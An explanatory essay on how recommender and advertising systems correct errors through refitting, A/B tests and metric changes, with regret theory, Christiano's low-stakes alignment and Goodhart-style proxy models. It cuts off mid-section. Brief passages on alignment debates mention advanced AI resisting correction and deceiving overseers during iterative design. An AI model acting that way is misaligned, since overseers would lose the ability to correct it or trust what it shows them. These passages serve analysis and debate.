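# Fast feedback in recommendation and advertising systems: how errors are corrected and where correction fails

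## How recommendation and advertising systems learn from user behaviour

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Such systems produce the Disney+ homepage, the "For You" feed on X and the "you may also like" row in an online shop. Advertising systems do much the same job, except that the items carry bids from companies willing to pay for a click or a view. Both kinds of system make an enormous number of small decisions, log what people do next, and use the log to improve later decisions.

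The earliest recommender systems asked people what they liked. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform staff and journalists, starts the history in the mid-1990s with GroupLens, which asked readers of the discussion forum Usenet to rate posts with a single keystroke. Most people were unwilling to rate everything they read, so designers turned to behaviour, first clicks and purchases, then comments and watch time. These recorded actions are usually called engagement. Engagement data is plentiful and arrives within seconds, but it is a proxy, meaning a measured quantity that a system optimises in place of a value that is hard to measure. Early news recommenders took a click on a headline as a sign that the reader found the article valuable, but clickbait attracts clicks to articles that readers do not find valuable.

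Correction happens at three levels. Software refits its predictions to new behaviour, usually without human review. Companies test new versions of the product on some of their users and keep the versions that score better. Occasionally, people inside a company decide that they have been measuring the wrong thing. Much of the disagreement about whether fast feedback makes these systems good is about which errors each level can detect.

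### From prediction to refitting

X has disclosed more about its feed than other social networks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages in the 2025 version of the code. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user doesn't follow. Models score the candidates. Filters, some before the scoring and some after it, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and lays out the page.

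The scoring stage turns predictions into a decision. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, and so on down a list of possible actions. The software multiplies each probability *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the products:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

X published its working weights in August 2026. The Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for reporting the post. Suppose the model gives our post a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.002% chance of a report. The score is 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.005, or about 0.065. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers concluded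 after the release. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would hardly affect the score.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities in this formula, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. The platform can learn from a log of replies that a 1% forecast was too high, but not that 5 is the wrong weight for a reply.

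The post then appears on the user's screen and the platform logs any response. Users often do nothing, which is hard to interpret. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *X-split Argus*, a paper on a click-prediction model for a large ad exchange, that someone who did not click an ad may never have seen it. When they had the model treat each showing without a click as slightly less than a definite "no", its prediction error fell by about 0.18%.

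The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that its probabilities fit the logged responses better, and the adjusted model scores the next candidates. This repeated refitting to recent behaviour is the training loop. The system partly shapes that behaviour, since people can respond only to what it shows them.

The time a system takes to learn from user behaviour varies a lot, even between parts of the same system. Ploshkin and colleagues refit their deployed model every day on the last three days of responses. Preparing the data, training and deployment all take time, so the newest clicks behind a live prediction are one to two days old. The advertising surface handles roughly a hundred thousand requests per second, so about 9 to 17 billion requests arrive before a click can change the model's parameters. When the team stopped updating a model, its advantage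 of roughly 0.8% over the previous system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, a gradual decline but enough to justify daily updates.

The same system also takes a user's latest actions as input, so somebody who starts clicking on tents can see more tents long before any refit. The refit, a day or two later, updates the general patterns the system has learned about which people are interested in tents.

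Other companies have shortened that wait. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to an early ranking stage of Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video feed. This stage uses a stored numerical description of each video, and updates to those descriptions now reach the live system in about 20 seconds instead of about five minutes. The figure excludes other parts of the model, which are delivered separately. In a test after launch, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled. *LFM4Ads* (2025) reports that an advertising model at the Chinese company Tencent updates its parameters whenever a user's reaction to an ad arrives. *DRanker* (2026) describes a slower system, a Disney+ homepage ranker that learns from a daily batch of data and is retrained several times a week.

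Much of the remaining delay comes from transferring updates, because large models are often trained and served on separate machines. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a fast commercial network takes more than 26 minutes. On data from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, they found that accuracy fell while the serving model went without updates and recovered sharply when one arrived.

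### The search-ad auction

Search advertising shows the training loop in its simplest form because the score has only two parts. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the basic scheme in work on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Each advertiser bids the most it would pay for a click. A bid earns the search engine nothing unless someone clicks, so the engine scores each ad by multiplying the bid by the predicted probability of a click. It shows the ads with the highest scores, provided they clear a minimum. Under the generalised second-price rule, each winning advertiser pays, per click, the smallest bid that would have kept its ad's place.

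Suppose advertiser A bids $2 per click, and the model predicts that 5% of viewers will click its ad. The ad's score is the bid times the predicted click rate, or 0.10. Advertiser B bids $1.50 with a predicted rate of 4%, for a score of 0.06. A wins the page's only slot and pays $1.20 per click, the bid at which its score would equal B's. The system shows A's ad 10,000 times. The model predicted 500 clicks, but the ad gets 200.

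When the model is refit with the standard loss function for click prediction, each click pushes the estimate up in proportion to 1 minus the prediction, and each non-click pushes it down in proportion to the prediction. At a prediction of 5%, the upward push from the 200 clicks is 200 × 0.95 = 190 and the downward push from the 9,800 non-clicks is 9,800 × 0.05 = 490, so the estimate falls. The pushes balance at 2%, where both equal 196. A real model pools evidence across many ads, so its estimate would not land exactly there, but it would move in the same direction. At 2%, A's score is 0.04, and B takes the slot.

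If B's 4% click rate is accurate, it will draw 400 clicks in the next 10,000 showings. At $1.00 per click, the search engine will earn $400, compared with $240 from A's 200 clicks, without any employee having had to notice that A was performing poorly.

A third ad, C, promises a free phone but leads to a page of spam. It bids $1, and 8% of the people who see it click, but none of them are glad they did. Once C has been shown enough times for the model to learn this click rate, it scores 0.08 and replaces B. The advertiser pays 75 cents a click, so 10,000 showings bring in $600. That is twice as many clicks as B got and 50% more revenue. The same scoring calculation that removed A has promoted C, and the training loop has no error to correct because the model predicts C's click rate accurately.

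Ads like C are a known problem. Bottou and colleagues mention advertisers whose deceptive ads draw many clicks and send people to spam sites. They also note that users who see too many irrelevant ads eventually learn to ignore ads altogether or switch to a competitor. Search engines responded by adding terms for user satisfaction or ad relevance to the score. A penalty of 0.03 would lower C's score to 0.05 and give B its slot back. But the penalty has to be based on evidence other than clicks, which somebody has to decide to collect.

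### Three levels of correction

The training loop detects a prediction error when the system shows something and logs a different response from the one it expected. This catches many errors, but the log only covers what was shown. If the model overrates an ad, the ad gets shown and the mistake appears in the log, but an underrated ad may never win a slot, so it gets no clicks to raise its estimate. Even a full log can mislead about what caused the clicks, as Bottou and colleagues found in Bing's data.

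Refitting also does not change the system's design. To compare designs, companies use A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare a metric. Random assignment means that a difference too large to be noise comes from the version rather than from the kind of people using it. In the testing loop, companies run these tests repeatedly and keep the better-scoring version each time.

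*X-split Argus* reports a seven-day test in which a new model and the old one each served 6% of the traffic on the company's largest advertising surface. The new model raised clicks by 2.96% and the company's main metric for accepting advertising changes by 4.65%. That metric is the monetary value of conversions, the purchases or other results that advertisers want, at a given advertising budget. A reversed test a month after launch confirmed the gains.

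The choice of metric matters more here than the statistics. If a change to the auction let in more ads like C, it would pass a test judged on clicks or immediate revenue, even with flawless randomisation. It would probably fail a test judged on conversions, because people who land on a spam page don't buy anything. The testing loop can detect only differences between versions that move the chosen metric, among the users in the test, before the test ends.

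Bottou and colleagues wrote that a test at Bing typically ran for a couple of months, which made it too slow and too expensive for routine development. A seven-day test is quicker, but some effects take longer to appear. At Instagram, Na and colleagues found that short tests understated the benefit of giving more room to brand-new videos, which draw less engagement at first than established ones, so the team also relied on longer experiments. In advertising, several advertisers compete in every auction, so it is hard to split them into separate groups the way one splits users, and an experiment on users can miss how advertisers change their bids.

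Companies are now automating parts of the testing loop. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes AI agents that propose settings for a live recommender, including how to combine its different predictions into one score. A/B tests of the proposals showed gains in engagement. Automation speeds up the search for settings that do well on the metric, but it does not test whether the metric is a good one.

That question belongs to the third level, the decision to change what the system measures or how much each measurement counts. Search engines made such a decision when they added satisfaction to the ad score, and YouTube did when it stopped treating watch time as the whole of satisfaction. Adjusting a weight is a smaller change of the same kind. According to Li and Gao, the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5 and left a like at 0.5, so one predicted reply now counts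 for as much as 10 predicted likes, down from 27. A company can test how such a change affects replies, likes or time spent, but a person still has to decide which of those results to aim for.

No automatic loop runs at this level, so someone has to notice that the metric leaves something out. The evidence usually comes from outside the click log, and the most direct way to get it is to ask users. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with its recommendations. Companies usually train a model to predict the answers and add the prediction to the score, alongside predicted clicks and likes. In principle, this could demote ad C within days. But Partnership on AI explains that survey answers are scarce, because people do not open an app to fill in surveys and stop answering if asked too many questions, and that those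 who do answer are not typical. User controls such as a "see less often" button also provide little data. Workshop participants who operated recommender systems said that only one or two percent of their users ever used one.

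## Theory: when fast feedback corrects errors, and when trial and error runs out

In the auction example, refitting corrected the estimate for a single overrated ad. A system that makes billions of decisions also has to learn faster than its mistakes accumulate. Online learning, the branch of machine-learning theory that studies repeated decisions with feedback after each one, has theorems that guarantee this under certain conditions.

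### Regret and the square root of T

Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes the problem as a game of *T* rounds. In round *t* the learner picks a setting *x*ₜ, such as the parameters of a click model. Only afterwards does it receive the loss function *f*ₜ, which assigns a loss to every setting it could have picked, and it pays *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ). Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single setting, with both sums running over all *T* rounds:

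regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − minₓ Σ *f*ₜ(*x*)

The benchmark is a single setting, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the learner's average loss per decision approaches the benchmark's average or falls below it.

*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced a simple method that achieves this, now known as online gradient descent. After each round, the learner moves its setting a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss fastest. If the step leads outside the allowed range, the learner moves to the nearest allowed point. The click model takes this kind of step when it raises its prediction a little after a click or lowers it a little after a non-click.

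The guarantee requires the losses to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so that going downhill from any point leads to the bottom. Hazan shows that regret over *T* decisions is then at most 1.5 × *GD*√*T*, where *D* is the greatest distance between two allowed settings and *G* is the steepest slope of any loss. If *GD* is 1, the limit is 150 over 10,000 decisions and 1,500 over a million, so the limit on average regret per decision falls from 0.015 to 0.0015.

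The proof tracks the distance between the learner's setting and the benchmark's. If the learner does worse than the benchmark in some round, the downhill direction points at least partly towards the benchmark, because the loss is convex. The larger the excess loss, the more a small step reduces this distance. The distance starts at no more than *D* and cannot fall below zero, so the learner can do badly only a limited number of times.

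A step can also carry the learner past the point where it should stop. With a fixed step size η, combining the two effects bounds regret by *D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2. The first term is large when steps are too small, because the learner is slow to leave a bad starting point, and the second is large when steps are too big, because the learner keeps reacting to noise. Setting η to *D*/(*G*√*T*) balances the terms and gives a bound of *GD*√*T*. Hazan's version shrinks the steps over time, so it works without knowing *T* in advance, but its bound is 1.5 times as large.

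This proof holds even if an adversary picks the losses, so one round need not resemble another. That makes the result attractive for feeds and auctions, where news, seasons and competitors keep changing the problem. But regret is measured against the best *fixed* setting, and if tastes change so much that no fixed setting does well, a system can have low regret and still perform poorly.

In general, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. A version of Hazan's argument shows this with coin tosses. If a learner calls a million fair tosses, any strategy will get about 500,000 right. The benchmark is whichever would have scored better, calling heads every time or calling tails every time. Because one side usually comes up more often, the benchmark gets about 400 more calls right on average, so the learner has an average regret of about 400 whatever its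 strategy. When every loss curves sharply around its minimum, some methods can achieve regret that grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

A recommender also learns only how the ad it showed performed, not how another ad would have done. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) extended gradient descent to learners that observe only the loss from the option they chose. The learner can still estimate which direction reduces the loss, but from much less information. *Improved Regret for Bandit Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2024) gives the resulting regret as growing with *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 over a million decisions, compared with 1,000 under full feedback. The average loss still falls towards the benchmark, but much more slowly.

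### Low-stakes alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) uses regret to identify the part of that problem that retraining can handle. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

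In the formal version, a system receives inputs *x*[1], …, *x*[*T*] and produces outputs *y*[1], …, *y*[*T*]. Let *U*[*t*](*y*) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system gives output *y* at time *t* and then behaves as people want at every later step. Let ρ be the largest possible difference in *U*[*t*] between two outputs, which is the most expected value that one bad decision can lose. The latency *k* is the number of decisions before feedback can change the system, so data up to time *t* can influence the decision at time *t* + *k*. The goal is to come within order ρ*k*√*T* of the total value that a well-behaved system would have achieved.

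The definition of *U* assumes that the system will behave well after the current decision, though it may not. This assumption lets the costs of single decisions sum to the whole gap between a perfect system and the real one. Suppose a perfect system makes all *T* decisions, and the real system then takes them over one at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement changes the total by the cost of exactly one decision, so the whole gap is the sum of these costs, which is a regret. If the trainers can compute *U* and the loss is convex, gradient descent keeps this regret down to the required order. Christiano works through the case *k* = 1 and expects longer latencies to work in much the same way.

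This is also why retraining can cope with changing inputs. A model trained on last year's posts may fail on this year's, so its designers would normally have to anticipate the change. In a low-stakes setting, they can let the model fail for a while as it adapts to new data, because each failure does little harm.

The bound weakens quickly as latency grows. If ρ = 1 and *T* = 1,000,000, the system can lose at most 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, the bound with *k* = 100 is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, a tenth of that maximum. With *k* = 10,000 it is 10,000,000, ten times the maximum, so it is useless.

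A better bound exists for the convex case. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) opens with the example of a recommender that must choose something for each new user before the clicks of earlier users have arrived. It reports that with a fixed delay the best achievable regret is of order √(*T*(delay + 1)), which is √(*kT*) in Christiano's notation. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives a rate of the same form for gradient methods.

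| Latency *k* | Christiano's bound, ρ*k*√*T* | Tighter rate, ρ√(*kT*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

For the ad exchange described earlier, a one-day delay makes *k* about nine billion. The looser bound would then exceed the maximum possible regret for more than 20 million years. Under the tighter bound, average regret is of order √(*k*/*T*), which depends only on the ratio of the delay to the running time. With a one-day delay, it falls to a tenth of the maximum after 100 days.

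The exchange does better than these worst cases because its problem changes slowly, as the gradual decline of the model left without updates suggests. But the same worst-case arithmetic implies slow correction for harms that take a long time to show. If the damage from a recommendation becomes measurable only after a year, the average would take 100 years to fall to a tenth.

Occasional late feedback is less of a problem. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that how much delay hurts a learner depends on the sum of all the delays, and that the learner can do better by ignoring a few exceptionally late results. A shop can do without data on some purchases that customers make weeks after seeing an ad. Late feedback is a bigger problem when all the evidence of some kind of harm is late.

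### What the guarantee assumes

Besides timely feedback, Christiano's argument depends on a correct objective, small stakes, and a learner that behaves roughly as it would with convex losses.

The last of these is false as stated for modern recommenders, because neural networks do not have convex losses. Christiano admitted this and offered a heuristic argument instead. He argued that when gradient descent gets stuck short of the optimum, well-behaved and badly behaved models both suffer, so the sensible benchmark is the best model that training can find. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and he was prepared to change his mind if others were not. His ideal system also changes over time while the standard benchmark stays fixed, but this did not worry him much, since similar methods can handle some moving benchmarks.

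One reply under the post objected that the benchmark, the "best learnable model", might still be worse than whatever people would otherwise have used, such as human judgement or a different kind of system. This objection matters for recommenders because a feed could have almost no regret against the best neural network of its type and still be worse for its users than a plain chronological list.

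The requirement that stakes be small is stricter than it sounds, because *U* counts everything that follows from a decision. Recommending the wrong tent does almost no harm, but recommending a video that leads somebody to try a dangerous drug may result in a death, however little the click was worth. The working notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a harder case, in which a catastrophe needs 100 preconditions, each harmless alone. This counts as high-stakes under Christiano's definition, because once 99 are in place, a single decision can supply the last one.

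Serious harm is still possible in a low-stakes setting. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. Retraining prevents this only if the objective measures the deterioration, and a click model can have almost no regret even on a harmful ad like C, the free-phone scam.

According to another reply under the post, retraining spares the model from having to generalise to new situations, but the training signal then has to be right in every one of them. When a new kind of video appears, for example, the model can learn within days who watches it, but refitting to watch time can't establish whether watching it is still a sign of enjoying it. A later commenter was more optimistic and thought existing techniques were good enough to call low-stakes alignment solved, but offered no formal proof.

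### Goals that trial and error cannot reach

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) had already described what might happen without a correct objective. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages, see which ones work and improve them. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. No quick measurement shows whether the friend has succeeded, so the friend has to understand why some kinds of help lead to better judgements. The friend can still use data, but only if they know what it is evidence of.

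Christiano worries that machine learning will make people much better at tasks like the campaigner's than at tasks like the friend's. People will build proxies for what they care about, and the proxies will diverge from it. For a time people will notice and patch the proxies, as search engines did when they added relevance to the ad score. Eventually the patching will become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will leave that to trial and error too, using another measurable target. This is a forecast about a world in which AI runs much of the economy. Recommenders have gone only part of the way, since people still choose the metric.

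John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes a broader case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He starts from the ordinary engineering cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and looks for ways the cycle can break.

Problems can be hidden instead of fixed. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selecting for a good-looking dashboard is enough. Something similar could happen with the penalty for reports in X's scoring formula. The penalty depends on how likely the user being shown a post is to report it, so a false post is penalized least when it is shown to people who believe it.

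People can also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. An A/B test can similarly miss an effect on sleep if nobody thought to measure sleep. Asking experts what to measure helps only if the person asking can tell good experts from bad ones.

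Some harms also appear slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory tests of the fuel could not show what decades of exposure would do to people. This is another case of the latency problem, and no algorithm can remove the delay.

### Whether people notice, and what they do then

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply to Christiano on the forum LessWrong, the user Grue_Slinky argues that people usually notice when a new tool is solving the wrong problem and stop using it there. The example is George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving linear optimisation problems in the 1940s. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds, he gave up and ate sensibly.

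Dantzig could see that 500 gallons of vinegar was a mistake before he followed the advice. A commenter argued, roughly, that early algorithms gave advice people could ignore, whereas a learning system acts on the world while people are still finding out what it does, and its errors are subtler. A feed that shows slightly too much outrage, for example, is harder to recognize as a mistake.

Grue_Slinky also asked why there was so little sign of the predicted failure when so much machine learning was already in use by 2019. Some replies pointed to social media. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that click-maximising recommenders push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. This mechanism is possible but needs measurements to support it. Another objection was that measurability is only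 one of machine learning's weaknesses, along with its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty with causation. This objection is weaker for recommenders, which have plenty of data.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, expected public failures to keep trial-and-error systems in line. In his example, a system told to reduce crime figures might make the crime-report form longer, but people would soon notice and patch it. The system would need many such attempts to find a trick that nobody noticed, and Hobson thought the remaining mismatch would be moderately minor. The example can also be read less hopefully, because patching removes only the tricks people can see and leaves the rest in place, which is Wentworth's hidden problem.

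Clarke lists reasons why people may leave a bad proxy in place even after recognising the problem. If only one company drops the proxy, it may lose ground to competitors. Those who profit from it can lobby against change. People can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the visible figures look good. Society may come to depend on the system. Advanced AI might also eventually resist being corrected, though this is the only one of these reasons that requires a system more capable than a recommender.

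One of Clarke's examples is CompStat, a system without AI that American police departments use to track crime. It helped to make cities safer at first, but it also gave officers a reason to under-record offences. According to the podcast that Clarke relies on, New York's reported crime was down 80% one year, while officers put the real fall at around 40%. Even a 40% fall is a large improvement, which is partly why such measures are hard to give up. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, added in the comments that a flawed algorithm should be compared with the flawed human decisions it replaces. Clarke agreed, but noted that adopting the algorithm could make it harder to remove later.

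Carl Shulman doubted that the slow decline in Christiano's essay would last. He argued that people with even fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo things like Facebook's click-maximisation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would probably go on to lose control altogether. The argument depends on AI that can tell manipulation from good service, so it gives little reason to expect correction in systems whose only evidence is a click log.

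Critics objected that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. He mainly criticized training AI on human ratings, which he said hides problems. A commenter answered that such training fixes some problems and hides others, and that the balance could decide the outcome in cases of medium difficulty. Wentworth replied that those cases are rare, because ordinary commercial pressure already fixes the problems customers can easily see. The commenter seems to be right about recommenders. Adding predicted survey answers to a recommender's score can remove a lot of clickbait while leaving subtler faults in place, and a feed can stay partly repaired for years.

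*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether very careful people could start with a human-level AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it fully does. The essay sorts Wentworth's obstacles into three groups and guesses the chance that each is fatal, giving 25% for sudden jumps in ability, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about the goal. Multiplying the chances of surviving each gives about an 11% chance of surviving all three. The guesses are rough, and multiplying them assumes that the obstacles are independent, which is a simplification. The essay concludes that success is unlikely but possible, since each test a system passes is some evidence that it has learned what was intended, much as a student who solves increasingly hard equations has probably learned algebra.

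Wentworth disagreed about the value of such evidence. He wrote under the essay that when people measure something easy in place of something hard, they often misunderstand how the two are related and may not even change their minds in the right direction. He made an exception for markets, which can correct errors when enough customers can recognise a problem. Much of advertising meets that condition. People who land on ad C's spam page know at once that something is wrong, and advertisers can count their sales. It is much harder for someone to judge how two years of scrolling have shifted their opinions or habits, because they can't know how those years would have gone with a different feed.

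## Theory: models of optimising a proxy for what people value

The free-phone ad, which got clicks but pleased nobody, is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

Suppose a site has 10,000 videos. Ten are clickbait that nobody enjoys, and each of these is clicked by 10% of viewers. Among the rest, better videos get more clicks, from 2% of viewers for the worst to 6% for the best. Click rate is then a good guide to quality across the whole site. A feed drawn from the top half by click rate shows better videos than a random feed would, even though 10 of its 5,000 candidates are clickbait, but a feed limited to the top ten is all clickbait.

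*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes this precise by keeping only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and tracking the expected value of the true goal as the threshold rises. That value rises to its maximum in the best case and falls to its minimum in the "strong" Goodhart case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes the difference to the tails, or how common extreme values are. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, strict selection mostly picks options whose scores are wrong. If the site also had a hundred masterpieces that 20% of viewers clicked, the top ten would all be masterpieces, and stricter selection would help.

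### Leaving out something people value

The videos compete only for a place in the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies what happens when improving one thing uses up resources that something else needs. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a system improves a proxy that covers only some of them until the proxy can go no higher.

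Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four scores. Attention and screen space are finite, so the model caps the sum of the squared scores at 100. Each extra point on a score therefore uses more of the 100 than the last. Raising a score from 1 to 2 uses 3, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

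Suppose a chronological feed starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system raises the two measured scores together:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

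In the first half of the table, optimising the proxy also raises true utility, because the feed started with little revenue and little good engagement, and gaining more of both was worth losing some diversity. After the third row, the same trade lowers true utility. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers true utility by 12%, but a dashboard that displays only the proxy would show an improvement in every row.

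Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising a proxy that omits an attribute people value eventually drives true utility below any given level, whatever optimisation method the system uses. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough to push utility that low. In the table, the omitted scores cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1.

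The result also depends on the system optimising the proxy to its limit. A platform that stopped at the third row would have left its users better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents in general. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But for any amount of information, some proxy with that much information will improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

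Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask whether people can avoid the decline by changing the proxy along the way, as a company does when it changes its metric. The answer depends on each attribute's sensitivity, their term for the utility it adds per unit of the budget it uses. At the start of the table, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity about 0.07. In the third row, all four attributes have a sensitivity of 0.1. By the fifth row, revenue is at about 0.07 and diversity at 0.5, so diversity and well-being now belong in the proxy and revenue does not.

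If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small gains in the proxy also increase true utility. People can therefore take a series of safe steps by revising the proxy each time before the system moves too far. This works only if the system does not waste resources. A wasteful system might destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the system can also hold the omitted attributes constant at each step, and the proxy pairs the most sensitive attributes with the least sensitive ones, repeated revision leads to the best possible state.

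These results are encouraging for self-correction, but they assume that people can see the whole state of the world at every revision, including the attributes they left out of the proxy. They also require that the system not change the world faster than people can react. A company that ships changes after seven-day tests but learns about well-being only once a year may already be well past the third row when the evidence arrives.

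### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that aims only to make its users happy but misjudges what they want, because it infers this from what they do. Economists call wants inferred this way revealed preferences. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

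In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive side and the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also takes the place of whatever else the user could be doing, which the model values at 1.

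A session therefore has two phases. The reflective side gains *v* − 1 per item for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Then it wants to leave, but impulse keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a loss of 1. Adding the phases gives:

utility = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away altogether.

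When *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, the average session with no moreishness lasts 10 items and has a value of 5. Raising *p* to 0.5 lengthens the session to 11 items and cuts its value to 4. At *p* = 0.75 the session lasts 13 items and has a value of 2, and at five-sixths it lasts 15 items and has a value of 0. Any further increase makes the user quit. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to nothing, a pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

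Now suppose the platform leaves *p* at zero and finds content that holds the reflective side's interest for longer, so that *q* rises to about 0.933. The average session again lasts 15 items, but it is worth 7.5. Average session length can't distinguish this user from the one who gets nothing out of the visit. An A/B test that used session length as its metric would favour both changes. Even a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it used only behavioural data.

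Some moreish content makes users happier, however, if content that appeals more to impulse is also better. Let *v* rise by 0.4 for each unit of *p* in the example. Utility then peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. Engagement peaks at about 19 items, where utility is back to zero. Following engagement therefore raises utility at first, much as in the first half of the earlier table, but the platform can't tell from session length when to stop.

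In this argument, only the reflective side's preferences count as real, which is a moral judgement as much as a modelling choice. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives a philosophical defence of a similar judgement, arguing that behaviour is poor evidence of second-order desires (desires about which of one's desires to act on). Someone may watch a video only because it was eye-catching and have no preference for more like it, but a recommender that uses only behavioural data will offer more.

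Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit, and so quit exactly when the net benefit reaches zero. People who underestimate their own impulsiveness could keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, and the platform would never get the warning that their quitting would provide. But users may be able to train the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to people who choose what to engage with partly to influence later recommendations. A user who skips a tempting video gives up something now for a better feed later, so the strategy works only for people with enough foresight.

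### Counting choices without weighing them

Engagement can be a misleading measure of what people value even if nobody acts on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who always choose the best option in front of them. Their clicks show which option they preferred but not by how much.

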